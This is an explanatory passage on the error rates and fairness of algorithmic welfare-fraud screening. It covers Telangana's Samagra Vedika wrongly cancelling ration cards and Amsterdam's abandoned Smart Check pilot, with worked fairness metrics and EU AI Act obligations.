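| 0.7 | 900 of 1,000 | 360 of 9,000 | 10% | 4% |

The lower threshold finds 200 more car owners, but also takes food from 315 more families who have no car. In the state's accounts, all 515 cancellations look like savings. Amnesty International argues that governments have to justify the cost of such systems by finding enough fraud, which gives them a reason to accept more false positives. (One sentence of its explainer describes an incentive to reduce false *positives*, evidently a slip for false negatives.)

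Small matching errors also add up, because one disqualifying match is enough to make a whole family ineligible. If a family has four adults and the software checks each against five databases, it makes 20 comparisons. If each comparison has an independent 0.5% chance of a wrong match, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. For a single adult, it is about 2.5%. Large families may therefore face a higher FPR even if the software treats every record alike.

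### Wrong matches and cancelled cards

Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her family's ration card in 2016. Officials rejected her renewal application in 2021 because the system had wrongly matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a local charity, she traced the car's real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but rejected her again, this time because of her family's income. Al Jazeera found that the income was below the limit. By January 2024 she had gone more than seven years without the ration.

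Another applicant, Maher Bee, was also denied a card because of a car her family did not own. Her husband has a paralysed leg and cannot drive. In November 2023 the state's High Court found her eligible for a card, but only once the government issued new ones.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Not all of these decisions involved Samagra Vedika, which the food programme first used in 2016. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered field checks of about 1.9 million cards cancelled since 2016. The state received 491,899 applications for a check. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

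Al Jazeera concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected. That is true only of the applications processed. The share of all cancelled cards depends on the families whose cases officials had not checked:

| Assumption | Wrongly cancelled cards | Share of 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 15,471 approved cases were wrong | 15,471 | 0.8% |
| 7.5% of everyone who asked for a check | about 37,000 | 1.9% |
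| 7.5% of all cancelled cards | about 143,000 | 7.5% |

The true figure could be higher than any of these, because some eligible families may not have heard about the checks, and officials can make mistakes in a manual check too, as they did with Bismillah Bee's income. On the other hand, families who believe they are eligible have more reason to apply, which would make the share of errors among applicants unusually high. A family's circumstances may also have changed since it lost its card.

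Calculating the FPR requires the number of eligible families who kept their cards as well as a reliable count of wrongly cancelled cards. If 143,000 cancellations were wrong, the FPR would be 4.8% with 3 million eligible families and 1.8% with 8 million. The published numbers don't include the count of ineligible families who still have a card, which is needed to calculate the FNR, or the results for each group, which are needed to test parity.

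The government has said that the system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. This figure is also unclear, because it depends on what "cases" means. If it means cancellations, the error rate would be somewhat lower than the field checks suggest. If it means all 8 million families checked, the errors could affect up to 400,000 of them.

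Amnesty International tried to test EntityMatch, the Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. It planned to submit made-up records and see which ones the software matched. The price of access was too high, and the audit ended after a year without results. Such a test could have shown which kinds of names the software confuses, but not how many real families lost food, because Samagra Vedika may use different settings and certainly uses different data.

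The state continued to rely on the system, and South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that officials used it for new applications too. In July 2026 two rights organisations objected to the state's plan for a "unified card" that would use AI to profile every resident and remove the "human interface" from welfare. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reports that they also asked the government to audit Samagra Vedika, carry out the Supreme Court's order on field checks, and guarantee a human review before anyone loses a benefit.

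### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

Amsterdam began its project in 2019, the year a Dutch scandal broke over a childcare benefits system that wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

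Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw unusual access. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. The reporters therefore had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

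Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to trace back to individual inputs. It had 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not age, sex or nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. An application with a score above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the final decision.

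A claimant labelled "worth investigating" was not necessarily ineligible, because an investigation could end in a rejection, a smaller payment or just a request to correct the paperwork. The label also depended on the judgement of staff, which the city admitted was partly subjective.

### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares groups by sex, age, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship and parenthood. The first version of the model gave these results for citizenship:

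| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was 70% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, as measured by the FPR. The gap was about 30% when measured by the false positive share. The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, so the model's flags were less reliable for them.

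Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Officials thought the false discovery rate reflected efficiency more than the effect on vulnerable people.

The false positive share is not the same as the FPR, although people often confuse the two:

false positive share = FPR × share of applicants not worth investigating

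The table implies that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in the data were not worth investigating. Lowering the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7% would still leave an FPR of about 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The same share of each group's applicants would be wrongly flagged, but a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still run a higher risk. The city's measure suits its concern about burdens on whole communities better than it suits an individual's complaint that honest applicants should face the same risk whatever their nationality.

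Equalised odds requires equal false negative rates as well as equal false positive rates. The figures imply that the model missed 56% of the Dutch applications worth investigating and 41% of the non-Dutch ones, so it met neither requirement.

### Equal shares on past data

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reviewed the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap by Dutch citizenship, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

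To correct the gaps by nationality, the city reweighted the training data, which means that it made some past cases count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. One common version of the method uses these weights:

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
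| Not worth investigating | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

After reweighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to use traits associated with nationality to predict risk. Amsterdam shifted the weights in the same directions, and the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

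But the gap between men and women remained, and the FPR gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. As in the COMPAS dispute, an imperfect model usually cannot satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ, but a badly designed one could still improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes slightly too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

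Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for two broad groups could hide unequal results within them. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of migrant men and 15% of migrant women, and there were equal numbers of each, the overall rate for migrants would be 10%. That could match the rate for everyone else, even though migrant women were wrongly flagged three times as often as migrant men.

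### What happened in the live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The gaps returned, mostly in the opposite direction:

| Stage | Wrongly flagged more often, by citizenship | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | women |
| First model, past applications | non-Dutch, by 30% | men, by 14% |
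| Reweighted model, past applications | about equal | men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. A likely reason is that more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications worth investigating and 20% of the others:

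| Out of 1,000 applications | Training data | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 500 | 70 |
| of which flagged | 300 | 42 |
| Not worth investigating | 500 | 930 |
| of which flagged | 100 | 186 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 18% |
| False positive share | 10% | 18.6% |

The false positive rate is 20% in both columns, but most flags are correct in the first column and wrong in the second. The city could have reduced the number of flags by requiring a higher score.

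The same change can make equal false positive shares unequal. With the mix of applications in the past data, equal shares require the FPR of non-Dutch applicants to be about 1.3 times that of Dutch applicants. If nearly everyone in both groups has a sound application in live use, the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants will also be about 1.3 times that of Dutch applicants, even though the model has not changed. Equal FPRs would remain equal after this shift, provided that the model kept flagging sound applications in each group at the same rate as before.

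This explanation predicts more wrongful flags for non-Dutch applicants, but the Amsterdam pilot found more for Dutch applicants, so it cannot be the whole explanation there. The reweighting may have overcorrected. The training data covered only people the city had already investigated, so the correction may not have suited ordinary applicants. Similarly, in Kallus and Zhou's study, a cut-off based on past borrowers can fail for new ones. Staff judgments may also have contributed, because staff decided which flags were right and the pilot's gaps between groups were in the same direction as those in the caseworkers' own process.

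Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, which includes zero. If the rates were three times as high, at 30% and 36.6%, the same relative gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

This uncertainty may partly explain why the city's account is more favourable than the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, but the share that were justified changed little. Lighthouse also points out that the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening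 during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The city's claim of an improvement is therefore hard to establish.

### The recipients' council and the decision to stop

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected to the plan long before the pilot. It first discussed the plan in late 2021 and called for an end to it in March 2022. Members considered it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of risk, and worried that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

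They also thought the plan was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Out of every 1,000 applicants, the city would profile 970 honest people to look for 30 who had committed fraud. This objection would apply even if the model wrongly flagged the same small share of every group.

The city removed age and other potentially discriminatory inputs, but went ahead with the project. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the MIT Technology Review article on the project, reports that the pilot's manager doubted that the council would ever have approved it.

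In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. De Zwart had recommended stopping it earlier that month, arguing that the city had not shown the tool to be necessary or useful enough to justify the risk. Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve it. In April 2024, the city council backed the decision to stop. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

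Unequal treatment continued after Amsterdam stopped the model, because the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that going back to caseworkers was also a choice. A fair comparison between the model and caseworkers would need the caseworkers' error rates for the same period and the same kinds of applicants. The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

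De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to social assistance but do not apply. "Entitled" would then be the positive class, and a false positive might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Some systems that only prepare a human decision are exempt, unless they profile people. Smart Check scored applicants on their personal data, so it would probably count as high-risk even though staff made the final decisions.

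Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data for bias, make human oversight possible and monitor how the systems perform in use. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using one, and tell people when it contributes to decisions about them. Lighthouse Reports notes that high-risk systems must also be registered with the European Commission.

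These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that decide on public benefits.

The Act does not require a particular error rate, or equal error rates across groups. Two cities could therefore test the same model with different measures and reach opposite conclusions about its fairness. Before the pilot began, Amsterdam had done much of what the Act will require, including a human rights assessment, bias tests, an entry in a public register and human checks on every flag. None of this showed how the model would behave with new applicants. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established after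 it has happened. If so, the duty to monitor systems in use matters at least as much as the tests beforehand, and a city needs enough cases in each group to notice a gap before it harms many people.
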